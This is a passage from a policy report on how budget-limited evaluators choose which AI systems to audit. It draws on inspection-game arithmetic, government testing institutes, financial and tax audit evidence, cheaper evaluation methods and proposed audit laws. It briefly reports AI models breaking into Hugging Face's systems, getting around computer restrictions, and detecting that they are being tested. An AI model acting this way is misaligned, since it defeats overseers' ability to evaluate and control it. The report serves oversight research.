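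Systems can also be neglected because their developers don't seek outside evaluation. Brundage and colleagues describe participation as voluntary and limited to a few companies, and a developer that publishes no system card and invites no evaluators won't appear in the mapping. The mapping also depends on what companies and funders disclose, so it would miss confidential tests, including some by governments.

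### What government institutes test

Government institutes have more money than most academic groups and more influence with developers. The UK's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. Even a $20,000 benchmark run is a minor expense on that budget.

The institute has used these resources to test a fairly short list of leading models. It tested 16 in its first year, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, which uses the institute's original name. The total had passed 30 by early 2026, according to Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site that summarised the institute's own account. Eastern Eye names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the companies whose models the institute tests before wider deployment. The Star's *Inside the British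 lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including Claude and Gemini.

The thirty models the AI Security Institute has tested are a small fraction of those on the market; Reuel and colleagues catalogued 186 releases without trying to include everything. But the institute's selection is nearly the reverse of what the neglect argument predicts, since it covers few systems and concentrates on ones that are costly to evaluate. The institute has also studied some open models for their particular risks, and in October 2026 it published tests of open-weight models that work with proteins. These tests found that removing hazardous material from the training data was an effective safeguard, but that further training could sometimes undo it.

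The equivalent American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has done a similar number of evaluations with much less money. IFP, a US think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and considers that too small for its tasks. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations and had just signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing before and after release.

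The centre's public reports cover only a small part of its work, and the rest includes closed models that American companies provided under agreements. The public evaluations that NIST lists from 2025 and 2026 include a group of DeepSeek models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. All come from Chinese companies, and at least the last three are open-weight, so someone who read only these reports might think that the centre preferred models it could download for free.

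The centre's choice of Chinese models also follows from its instructions. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's current role under its new name, which is to assess the capabilities of both American and "adversary" systems, look for backdoors in the latter, and concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Chinese developers may be unwilling to cooperate with such tests, but the centre doesn't need their help once they publish a model's weights. Openness probably affects which foreign models the centre can examine thoroughly more than which ones it wants to examine.

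The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes third-party evaluations, as Charnock and colleagues point out. The code is addressed to developers, so it is largely the company that initially chooses the evaluator and the question for these tests, not the EU's AI Office, which oversees the models. A count of such tests would show more about how developers fulfil their obligations than about how a public evaluator spends a fixed budget.

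The British and American institutes depend on developers' cooperation to test closed models before release, so they cannot simply pick the model with the greatest expected harm. If a reckless company refused, they could not test its closed model before release, even if they expected that model to do the most harm. More money would let them test more of the models they are offered, or test them for longer.

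### How thoroughly evaluators test the models they cover

Well-known released models have good evaluation coverage, whether they are open or closed. How deeply these models are evaluated is a much bigger problem, and limited budgets do affect depth.

In July 2026, the UK institute warned that low-budget tests can underestimate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It said that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" and that readers should always interpret the results with the computing budget in mind (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

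This suggests a different form of the second premise. An evaluator can include a famous but expensive model and still save money by running fewer tasks, allowing fewer attempts or choosing an easier benchmark, while keeping the publicity. We can't tell how often this happens, because the studies of coverage record whether evaluators tested a model, not how much they spent on it. Kapoor and colleagues instead dropped the Opus run completely, so readers could at least see that it was missing.

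Shallow tests by different evaluators don't amount to a deep test if their results are hard to compare. Before the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, only two of its nine benchmarks had results for at least four of its models with the same scaffold, the software around the model. For the other seven, a difference between two models' published scores could have come from their scaffolds.

Even the best-funded evaluators mostly test what a model can do. Brundage and colleagues distinguish these tests from assessments of the whole organisation, which would also cover its security, its controls on users and how it makes decisions. A company could pass every test of its model and still have security too weak to stop someone stealing the weights. Budgets only partly explain the focus on models, since an organisation-wide assessment needs documents and interviews that the company must agree to provide.

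### Models that companies use only internally

Most of these figures leave out models that companies haven't released, including those they use internally. The academic studies count models that researchers could access, Reuel and colleagues started from official releases, and the mapping of system cards covers only models that have one. No outsider knows how many models are used only internally, so nobody can calculate what share of them has been audited.

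According to NIST's May 2026 announcement, the US government's CAISI has evaluated state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supplied versions with some or all safeguards removed, and the new agreements also allow testing in classified settings. CAISI gets far more access than academics do, but the public can't see the results or find out which models CAISI never received.

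Testing a model before release also doesn't show how a company uses it internally. Suppose a developer has several hundred copies of its newest model writing code for the company's own systems. A government tester with a separate copy might discover that the model can get around restrictions on a computer. To judge the danger inside the company, the tester would also need to know what the working copies can access, what monitors them and how quickly staff could stop them. Charnock and colleagues report that most third-party evaluations have been done without access to such live internal systems, so the few assessments inside OpenAI and Anthropic were unusual.

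Public reports can come too late. Reuel and colleagues found that developers published 13% of their own social impact results after releasing the model. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after its release. The delay is even longer if a company uses a model internally for months before announcing it, and a company that never announces a model may never publish a report on it.

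A preference for systems that are cheap to evaluate would explain little of this gap. Evaluators can't choose a model they don't know about, and even if they hear of one, they need the developer's permission to test it. In the inspection game, the developer of a secret model can be almost certain that no outsider will audit it, however much the inspector is willing to spend.

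## How developers respond when audits are unlikely or difficult

Part of the neglect argument's third premise is that unaudited developers comply less, whether because nobody checks them or because they make their systems hard to check. Financial regulators and tax authorities have encountered both responses.

### Companies far from the inspector

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the accounts of companies listed on American stock exchanges. It has offices in only a few cities, and its officials regard travel as a significant cost. Kedia and Rajgopal (2011), in *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?*, tested whether companies far from those offices misreport more. They found 331 companies that corrected their accounts between January 1997 and June 2002 to show lower profits, which suggests the original figures were inflated. For each of 985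 counties, they compared the county's share of these companies with its share of all public companies.

Counties with unusually many corrections were on average 392 km from the nearest main SEC office, compared with 254 km for counties with unusually few. After adjustment for local growth, the quality of state courts and other factors, a county within 100 km of an office had about 0.1 fewer companies that made corrections. The paper concludes that distant counties are three and a half times more likely to have a correction, but it gets that figure by dividing 0.1 companies per county by 2.8%, the share of all companies that made a correction. The average county had 0.34 companies that made one, so the difference is closer to 30%.

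The SEC also took action more often against companies near its offices, as we would expect if inspectors prefer companies that are less expensive to investigate. This extra attention should have exposed more false accounts nearby, so uneven detection is unlikely to explain why there were fewer corrections among nearby companies.

The main doubt is whether distance causes the misconduct. Companies in New York or Washington differ from others in many ways, and the adjustments can't account for all of them. Misconduct could also influence where companies locate. *Catch Me If You Can* (Calluzzo, Wang and Wu, 2015) found that companies that may have been committing fraud were more likely to move their headquarters to places where the SEC's regional office watched local firms less closely.

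Changes to the SEC's offices provide better evidence, because the companies didn't choose them. *It is Easy to Be Brave from a Safe Distance* (2017) reports that when the SEC closed offices, insider trading at nearby companies rose compared with similar companies elsewhere. In 2007, the SEC promoted its district offices to regional status, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *When the SEC Watches More Closely, Do Companies Take Fewer Risks?* (2026). The closer scrutiny that followed reduced the manipulation of reported profits, but companies also spent 6% less on research and development, according to Gies College of Business (2026). Inspectors may therefore also deter some lawful and useful activity.

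### Audit firms that inspectors could not visit

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Its mandate includes foreign audit firms with clients listed in the US, but some governments have refused to let its inspectors in. *Blind Spots*, an early version of a study of these refusals, says the governments cited sovereignty.

*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign audit firms that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The firms open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also manipulated profits less. The two groups showed no observable difference before inspections began, and an audit firm can't easily move to another country to avoid inspection, which makes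 it more likely that inspection access caused the later differences.

Still, the governments that admitted inspectors may have tightened other rules at about the same time, and those reforms could explain the effect. Local audit regulators probably don't explain it, because Lamoreaux found it both in countries that had one and in countries that didn't. One of the measures, whether the auditor warns about the client's survival, is also questionable. *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* found that audits with such a warning were more likely to have deficiencies, perhaps because auditors use the warning to protect themselves.

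Inspecting a firm seems to improve its work more than the threat of inspection alone. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied foreign audit firms' work for clients not listed in the US, which the inspectors had no mandate to check. This work improved after a firm's first inspection, by more than the threat alone had achieved. If AI developers respond similarly, an audit of one model could make a company more careful with its unaudited models.

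### When it pays to be hard to audit

A developer can raise the audit cost c and lower the detection probability d, for example by delaying access, limiting queries or keeping poor records. Either change increases the equilibrium violation probability, q* = c/(dH).

A developer gains nothing from a small increase in the cost of auditing its system. In the worked example, the large closed system costs $200,000 to audit. If its developer raises the cost to $400,000, the violation rate rises from 8% to 16%, which leaves the public worse off. But the evaluator still audits 40% of the time, and at that rate the developer does no better by violating than by complying.

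Obstruction benefits a developer only if it raises the cost of an audit above $2.5 million, where the evaluator gives up, or lowers d below 20%, where even a guaranteed audit no longer deters the developer.

This changes if the evaluator has a fixed budget. Suppose it can spend an average of $82,000 a year on auditing the large system, enough for the 41% audit probability that deters the developer. If the developer raises the cost of an audit by a quarter, to $250,000, the same money buys a probability of only 33%, and violating now gains the developer about $180,000 on average. Under a fixed budget, the developer can therefore profit from even modest obstruction, which an evaluator able to spend more could offset.

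There are limits to how far developers can obstruct audits or hide violations. No developer should spend more on obstruction than it gains from the violation, and refusing access may drive away customers or attract suspicion. Large violations are also harder to hide. In Lin and colleagues' model of data deletion, a company facing more deletion requests deletes less thoroughly. This makes its non-compliance so much easier to detect that the auditor can run fewer tests. They point out that audits in China have become less frequent while deletion requests have grown, although there could be many other reasons for that.

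### Staying just below a threshold

A company can also avoid close inspection by appearing small. Since 1995, a special unit of the Spanish tax authority has monitored companies with annual revenue above €6 million. The unit has more auditors per company than the rest of the authority, and better qualified ones. Tax rates and reporting rules are the same on both sides of the threshold, so any change in behaviour at €6 million is probably a response to monitoring.

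*Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) examined 285,570 companies with revenue between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007. Far more of them reported revenue just below €6 million than a smooth distribution would predict. The paper estimates that companies in the affected range reported €94,000 less revenue on average. Many of those companies didn't react, so the ones that did must have cut their reported revenue by more, an estimated €276,000 to €520,000.

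The accounts suggest that some companies hid sales to stay under the threshold, though others may really have sold less. Just below the threshold, spending on materials was unusually high compared with reported revenue, while spending on wages was unusually low. A company that had really sold less would have spent less on both. The Spanish tax agency has also described companies that split their business into several legal entities.

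The response was strongest in industries that sell mainly to other businesses, where transactions leave more records for an auditor to check, so companies seem to have avoided auditors most where audits would have been most effective. Companies above the threshold also reported taxable profits of about 6% of revenue, compared with 5% below it. This difference persisted far from the threshold, so it probably reflects both less evasion under closer monitoring and companies sorting themselves around the threshold.

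Some AI laws have similar thresholds, such as the 10^26 training operations in the Illinois audit requirement. A company just above that amount could train a little less, or perhaps argue that two stages of training belong to different models. The Spanish authority can compare a company's reported sales with its customers' records, but outsiders have few ways to check how much computing went into a model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that training computation was among the things developers were most secretive about.

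Even so, few developers are likely to train less for this reason. In Spain, the effect disappeared for companies whose true revenue was more than about 9% above the threshold, and AI training runs differ by much more than that. AI21 Labs, for example, reported about 6 × 10^23 operations in 2024, less than a hundredth of the Illinois limit. Spanish companies could also hide a sale and still keep the money, but a developer that trains less gets a weaker model.

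A fixed threshold may cause more trouble as the industry grows. The number of companies in the Spanish unit rose from 11,107 to 34,923 between 1995 and 2007, mostly because of ordinary economic growth, while its staff hardly grew. If training gets cheaper and the threshold stays at 10^26, AI audits could become less thorough in the same way.

### Looking good on audit days

Companies that must report regularly have further ways to avoid detection. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that, in each of twelve rounds, reports a fairness score based on a sample of its users. The auditor checks some rounds and flags a reported score that differs from the true one by more than chance would explain.

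That margin depends on the sample size. For a score of 50%, it is about 3 percentage points with a sample of 1,000 and almost 10 with a sample of 100. An auditor therefore needs the larger sample to catch a company that inflates its score by 5 points. The table shows how well three kinds of cheating work against different auditors.

| Company's strategy | Auditor checks a preset list of rounds | Auditor also requires a sample of at least 500 | Auditor checks more often after a suspicious result |
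|---|---|---|---|
| Inflates every report by 5 points | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Inflates reports and shrinks the sample to 100 | Not caught | Caught | Not caught |
| Inflates reports only in rounds without a planned audit | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |

The third strategy always works because the simulated company knows the schedule in advance, even when the auditor picks the rounds at random. Burnat and Davidson expect that it would not always work if the auditor announced only the probability of an audit and kept the dates secret. Their simulation uses summary figures from published audits of online platforms but no data on how real companies cheat, so it can show which loopholes a set of rules leaves open but not how many companies would use them.

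There is evidence that platforms have made outside checks harder. Burnat and Davidson cite their own earlier research, which found that X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta had restricted the API access that independent researchers relied on.

### Developers that became more open or more closed

AI companies have recently disclosed less to the public but given a few evaluators more access. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their models, including training data, risks and use. Wan and colleagues report that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost 2 to 6.

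Part of the fall comes from changes to the index, which used new indicators and added companies such as xAI, one of the two lowest scorers. Several companies also didn't prepare a report for the 2025 edition, so the researchers gathered the information themselves. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025.

Outside evaluators' private access has increased, at least at two companies. In 2025, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. By October 2026, six METR employees were working at Anthropic with company equipment and internal tools. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that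 Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from their publications.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors because the company signed them voluntarily, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. A company that grants access voluntarily can reduce it just as easily.

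### Innocent reasons to refuse, and reasons to invite auditors

A developer may have legitimate reasons to refuse access. Even the probabilities a model gives to possible next words can help a competitor work out the model's size and design, as *Expanding External Access* explains. Evaluators who can train a model further, or study the filters that protect it, learn information that would help an attacker if it leaked. A small company may not have the staff to supervise visiting evaluators. Chatbot usage records also contain private conversations.

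These reasons make refusal weak evidence of misconduct. As an invented example, suppose 10 of 100 developers are hiding something, and 9 of them refuse access, as do 45 of the 90 honest ones. Only 9 of the 54 that refuse, or 17%, are hiding something. If the evaluator offers safeguards, such as reading documents on the company's premises, and only 9 honest developers still refuse along with the 9 that are hiding something, the figure rises to 50%. Refusal is therefore stronger evidence of misconduct when it continues after an evaluator has dealt with the company's stated concerns.

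Other developers invite scrutiny because it helps them win business. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that companies selling mainly to other businesses are considerably more open than those selling to consumers. They score about five times as many points for disclosing the data, labour and computing behind their models, though the index includes only four of them. Their customers may demand this information before they buy. In finance, *Do U.S. Investors Value Foreign Component Auditors?* cites research finding that inspections of foreign audit firms raised investors' confidence in the accounts.

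This incentive may be weaker for the largest AI companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored near the middle of the index, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

### Whether unaudited AI developers behave worse

There appears to be no direct evidence that AI developers behave worse when nobody audits them. The financial studies make this plausible, but they concern companies that faced legal penalties. Many AI developers face no such penalties for failing a voluntary audit, so a higher chance of being audited might change their behaviour less.

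Comparing audited developers with the rest wouldn't show whether audits improve safety. Developers that expect good results are more likely to invite auditors, so the audited ones could be safer even if the audits changed nothing. Counting known incidents could have the opposite bias and make audited developers look less safe. The public knows a good deal about how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, partly because outside investigators examined the case. A similar failure at a company that admits no outsiders might never become public.

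AI has no equivalent of workers' compensation claims, which record harm independently of inspections and of what companies choose to report. Researchers will eventually be able to compare developers just above and just below the Illinois law's thresholds, but there may be too few such developers to learn much.

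## Ways to bring costly systems under audit

An evaluator that can't afford to audit a costly system can look for a cheaper or more reliable method, or for someone else to pay. In the example of 100 small systems and one large one, the evaluator has $100,000 a year but needs $142,500 to deter every developer, so its best plan is not to audit the large system. The table shows how changing one feature of the large system's audit affects that plan.

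| Change | Yearly cost of deterring the large developer | Best plan | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $80,000 | Deter the 100 small developers | $50 million |
| Audit cost (c) halves to $100,000 | $40,000 | Deter the large developer and 96 small ones | $53 million |
| Detection probability (d) doubles to 1 | $40,000 | Deter the large developer and 96 small ones | $53 million |
| The large developer pays for its own audits | Nothing | Deter all 101 developers | $55 million |

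With the audit cost halved, the evaluator is only $2,500 short of deterring everyone. To include the large system, it has to give up four small ones, where violations would do $2 million of harm in total. This is worthwhile if a violation at the large system would do more than $2 million of harm, down from $34 million at the original audit cost.

Doubling d saves as much as halving c because the evaluator can audit half as often. But each audit still costs $200,000, so an evaluator that can never spend more than $100,000 in a year can't afford one. Halving c brings the cost down to that limit. Better detection, however, can deter developers with more to gain. With d at 0.5, no audit probability deters a large developer that gains more than $2.5 million by violating, but raising d to 1 raises that threshold to $5 million.

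The developer only has to pay part of the cost of its audits. The evaluator is $42,500 a year short and audits the large system two years in five, so a fee of $106,250 per audit would close the gap. The fee doesn't weaken deterrence, because the developer pays it whether or not it has complied.

Das and colleagues prove a related result for their model of people who exaggerate claims. If the auditor can commit to a policy in advance and pays for each audit, lowering the audit cost or raising the penalty never makes the auditor worse off.

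### Cheaper tests

Evaluators can lower the audit cost c by using fewer test items. Shi and colleagues describe methods that pick a few representative questions and use them to estimate a model's score on the full set. This approach suits large question sets because many of the questions measure much the same thing.

Tests of agents are harder to shrink. They usually have far fewer tasks, and dropping some doesn't make the rest cheaper. Commit0, a benchmark in which agents write software libraries, has 54 tasks, and a single pass with Claude 5 cost $674, or more than $12 per task. Having few tasks also makes results less precise. If a model gets half its answers right, cutting a set of 10,000 questions to a random 400 raises the margin of error from about 1 percentage point to 5. TerminalBench, a test of command-line work, has only 89 tasks, so its margin is already about 10 points, and cutting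 it to 30 tasks would raise that to 18. Choosing tasks carefully can work better than choosing them at random, and Shi and colleagues cite research that cut costs by keeping only tasks of medium difficulty.

EarlyEval shortens evaluation runs. An agent's result is often clear long before the agent stops working. In one run of 45 steps, the agent made the correct one-line repair at step 23 and spent the rest of the run testing it. EarlyEval trains two small statistical models on other agents' past runs of the same benchmark. After every step, one estimates the agent's chance of success and the other its chance of failure. Once either estimate is high enough, EarlyEval ends the run and records the predicted result.

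On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped about 35% of runs early and predicted the result correctly in 95% of them. This saved 26% of the steps and about 30% of the tokens, and changed each agent's score by an average of 1.1 percentage points. If charges fell in proportion to tokens, a $715 pass with Claude 5 would cost about $500. On two other benchmarks, the method saved 13% to 25% of the steps. A lower confidence threshold saved 63% on SWE-bench Verified but changed scores by 4.1 points.

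The method needs past runs, so it can't help with new benchmarks, which evaluators need for the most capable models. It also saved less when the scaffold was unfamiliar. Shi and colleagues recommend it for comparing versions of an agent during development, but advise running agents to completion for published scores.

Stopping a run early could hide a dangerous ability that the evaluator is looking for. At the settings its designers chose, about one in ten of the TerminalBench runs that EarlyEval stopped as failures would have succeeded. That error rate is acceptable for a developer comparing two coding agents, but too high for an evaluator checking whether a model can break into a power station's computers.

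Cheaper computing also does little for deep audits, where most of the money goes on people. If computing makes up $40,000 of the large system's $200,000 audit, cutting the computing bill by a third lowers the yearly cost of deterrence from $80,000 to about $75,000, which is still too much. Making tests of small systems cheaper is not enough either. If those audits cost half as much, the evaluator would have $68,750 left after deterring all the small developers, and it would still leave out the large one.

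### A quick look at everyone, then depth

An evaluator can examine each system briefly and save full audits for those that show warning signs. Liu and Shen's *The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games* (AAAI 2026) adds a brief first check like this to a security game. The auditor investigates some targets for clues, such as odd entries in financial records, and then decides which to audit. The clues can be false alarms, and the investigation can miss a real attack.

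Liu and Shen simulated games with randomly drawn payoffs and costs. In one set, the auditor protected 50 targets with 5 units of audit resources and 0.1 units for the initial investigation. Even this small addition considerably improved the auditor's results when investigations used few resources and were fairly accurate. In another set, where clues were two to ten times as likely at a target under attack as at any other, the initial investigation saved significantly more audit resources than it used.

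That ratio decides whether the first stage is worth having. By their formula, the average cost of follow-up audits at a target that nobody attacks is

c[ra + (1 − r)a₀],

where a is the chance of an audit if someone did attack it, a₀ is the chance of an audit when no clue appears, and r is the rate of false clues divided by the rate of true ones. If false clues are rare, r is close to zero and the auditor pays for little more than the audits it makes without a clue. If they are as common as true ones, r is 1 and the cost is ca, exactly what it would be without the first stage.

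Suppose a quick look at the large system in the worked example costs $5,000 a year and finds a warning sign 40% of the time if the developer is violating, but 8% of the time if it isn't. The evaluator audits only when it sees a sign. A violator then faces the 40% audit probability needed to deter it, while a compliant developer triggers an audit 8% of the time, at an average cost of $16,000 a year. Deterrence now costs $21,000 a year instead of $80,000, and the evaluator can afford to deter everyone.

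This works until the false alarm rate reaches about 16%. If compliant developers set off the alarm as often as violators, the evaluator still spends $80,000 on audits, plus $5,000 on looks that provide no information.

The quick look may be nearly useless for a closed system. It would usually consist of queries to the public service, where the developer can recognise the evaluator's questions and the model can detect that it is being tested. Some problems don't show up in such queries at all. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. If an evaluator took clean results from these queries as reassuring, it would end up auditing mostly open systems, where the quick look works, even if closed ones were worse.

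The first stage could estimate how much harm a system could do instead of trying to detect violations. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list three measures of capability in rising order of accuracy and cost: the amount of computation used in training, benchmark scores, and tests for dangerous abilities. They propose these measures for deciding who may use a system, but an evaluator could use them to choose which systems to audit. They warn that training computation is a coarse measure, so an evaluator could prioritize a system with a high figure but shouldn't clear one just because its figure is low. Developers can withhold this figure too, in which case an evaluator could sensibly assume it is high.

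An evaluator also has to keep enough money for the second stage. The IRS had no staff left to audit the partnerships it had written to about discrepancies in their accounts.

### Reserved money and different scores

If an evaluator avoids costly systems because of how others judge its work, cheaper methods may only encourage it to do more small audits. A funder could reserve part of the budget for costly systems or for systems drawn at random. This changes the evaluator's objective and helps it commit in advance, because it can't later spend the reserve on easier targets.

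The size of the reserve matters. If the evaluator in the example had to reserve 10% of its budget for the large system, it would have $10,000 a year, enough for one audit every twenty years, which is too infrequent to deter the system's developer. A reserve of $80,000 would deter the developer but leave 68 small systems unaudited. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if a violation at the large system would do more than $34 million of harm.

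Evaluators could avoid this trade-off by pooling money. Suppose three evaluators each watch a different 100 small systems and all want to audit the same large one. After deterring the small developers, each has $37,500 left, too little to deter anyone else. Together they have $112,500, which is more than the $80,000 needed to deter the large system's developer, so they don't have to cut any audits of small systems. Funders would have to let them carry money over from year to year, because a single audit of the large system costs $200,000.

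Auditing a random sample of the systems an evaluator normally ignores would show how common problems are among them, but it takes more audits than most AI evaluators can afford. Suppose one small system in ten has a serious fault and an audit finds it 80% of the time. Five random audits a year would cost $25,000 and have about a two in three chance of finding nothing. After four years, there would still be a 19% chance that the evaluator had found no faults.

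Among large systems, drawing names can still deter violations, but there are too few such systems to produce useful statistics.

Funders could also change how they score evaluators. If every audit earns one point, an evaluator can earn 40 points by auditing small systems with the money it would need to audit the large one. Awarding points in proportion to cost would remove this bias, but an evaluator could then earn more by taking three months over a job that needs one. Better scoring may not be enough, since OSHA's records show no shift towards demanding inspections in the three years after it gave them extra credit. Awarding points for expected harm averted would be closest to what the funder wants. Someone other than the evaluator should estimate that harm, because the evaluator would have a reason to exaggerate the danger of whatever it had already decided to audit.

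### Making the developer pay

A regulator can charge developers a fee and use it to pay an evaluator that the regulator chooses. Alternatively, the law can make developers hire auditors themselves, as Illinois will from 2028. The cost is small for the companies such laws cover. For a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, a $200,000 audit would cost 0.04% of that revenue.

How the auditor is chosen and paid matters more than the amount paid. An auditor that depends on a developer for next year's contract has a reason to overlook problems, which lowers the detection probability d. In the example, a yearly audit no longer deters the large developer once d falls to 0.2. An auditor that found half of all violations but reported only 40% of those would lower d to 0.2, even though the developer had passed a full audit every year.

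*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of a remedy, run with the state regulator at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Some plants in the experiment kept choosing and paying their own auditors. A randomly selected group had auditors assigned to them at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

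Under the old system, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants they audited responded to the more honest reporting by reducing their pollution, and the reductions came mainly from those that had been polluting most.

The experiment doesn't show that central payment alone would have been enough, because the researchers introduced it together with random assignment, repeat measurements and, later, bonuses for accuracy. Some of these measures would be hard to copy in AI. A regulator can't assign auditors at random if only two or three organisations can do the work. Engineers can also remeasure a chimney, whereas two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a company's monitoring of its own models is adequate. But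 a second team could repeat many capability tests if the developer had to keep a copy of the model and its settings, and the regulator could pay for occasional repeats.

Proposals for AI audits mostly keep the developer as the client. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and let companies pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The payment rule would prevent a bonus for a clean report but leave the developer free to hire a more lenient auditor the following year. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but an auditor with only a handful of developers as clients would find it hard to stay financially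 independent of them.

Much of this problem would go away if developers paid a levy into a central audit fund and a regulator chose the auditor and the questions. The levy would still give companies near the legal threshold a reason to stay below it, as Spanish firms did to avoid closer tax monitoring. If the law covered small developers too, some might give up a harmless model rather than pay.

### Legal rights of access

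Outside funding can't secure access that a developer refuses to give. A legal duty to admit evaluators and hand over documents can lower the audit cost c by avoiding months of negotiation, and raise d by giving evaluators information they can't get through queries. The penalty F rises if the law also punishes developers for violations or for misleading the auditor. Doubling F for the large system would have the same effect on the evaluator's best plan as doubling d.

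The EU's AI Act already contains such a duty. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to assess compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the power to fine providers of general-purpose models began in August 2026.

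That fine could reach €300 million for a company with revenue of €10 billion, so a refusal would be expensive if the company expected the office to pursue it. But the Act doesn't say how many models the office must evaluate each year, so an understaffed office could still spend its time on paperwork or on the providers that are easiest to deal with.

US state laws have focused on disclosure. The Decoder describes California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency bills. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes also requiring developers to publish regular risk reports and engage an independent evaluator, which it says would go further than the law in those two states. The yearly Illinois audits will go beyond disclosure, but they don't have to examine the models in depth.

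Several federal proposals in 2026 went further:

- In June, a bipartisan House draft called the Great American AI Act proposed audits of leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years.
- Anthropic published a framework the same month that would require independent testing for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. Quartz (2026) reports that it would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.
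- In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes. It would override state AI laws too.

If a freeze on state laws began in 2027, it could suspend the Illinois audits before the first one takes place. This would matter less if the federal audits were deeper, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a safety group that thought the House draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

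Mandatory testing can also run into the same budget problem it is meant to solve. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed federal framework under which CAISI, the US government's testing centre, would have to evaluate leading models before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and if it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. The institute concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's staff and tools allowed. Suppose five companies each released three models a year and CAISI could finish six evaluations in time. The other nine models would be released without a finished evaluation, and they would probably be the ones that took longest to test.

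The institute also questions the plan to build a new industry of private assessors. It suggests that government assessments could be quicker and more independent, since there are only about five leading companies to cover. The small number makes this more practical than it would be in tax or workplace safety. In the worked example, auditing five large systems every year would cost $1 million.

Requiring the evaluator to finish before release would reverse the incentive. The developer would lose money from every delay, so it would have a reason to hand over access quickly. But the evaluator would be under great pressure to finish, and an understaffed one could hold up harmless models for months.

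The power to block models is itself contentious. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after completing their assessment to report it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic agreed to revise it. The high threshold would weaken deterrence, because an audit that found serious violations below it would not affect release. Unless the law also imposed fines for those violations, F would stay close to zero for most of what auditors find.

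Others suspect the motives behind strict rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting to lock in its own dominance. Revenue and spending thresholds partly address this objection because they exempt small competitors, but they don't help a company that has just crossed them and has fewer lawyers and safety staff than Anthropic.

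### Evaluators inside the laboratories

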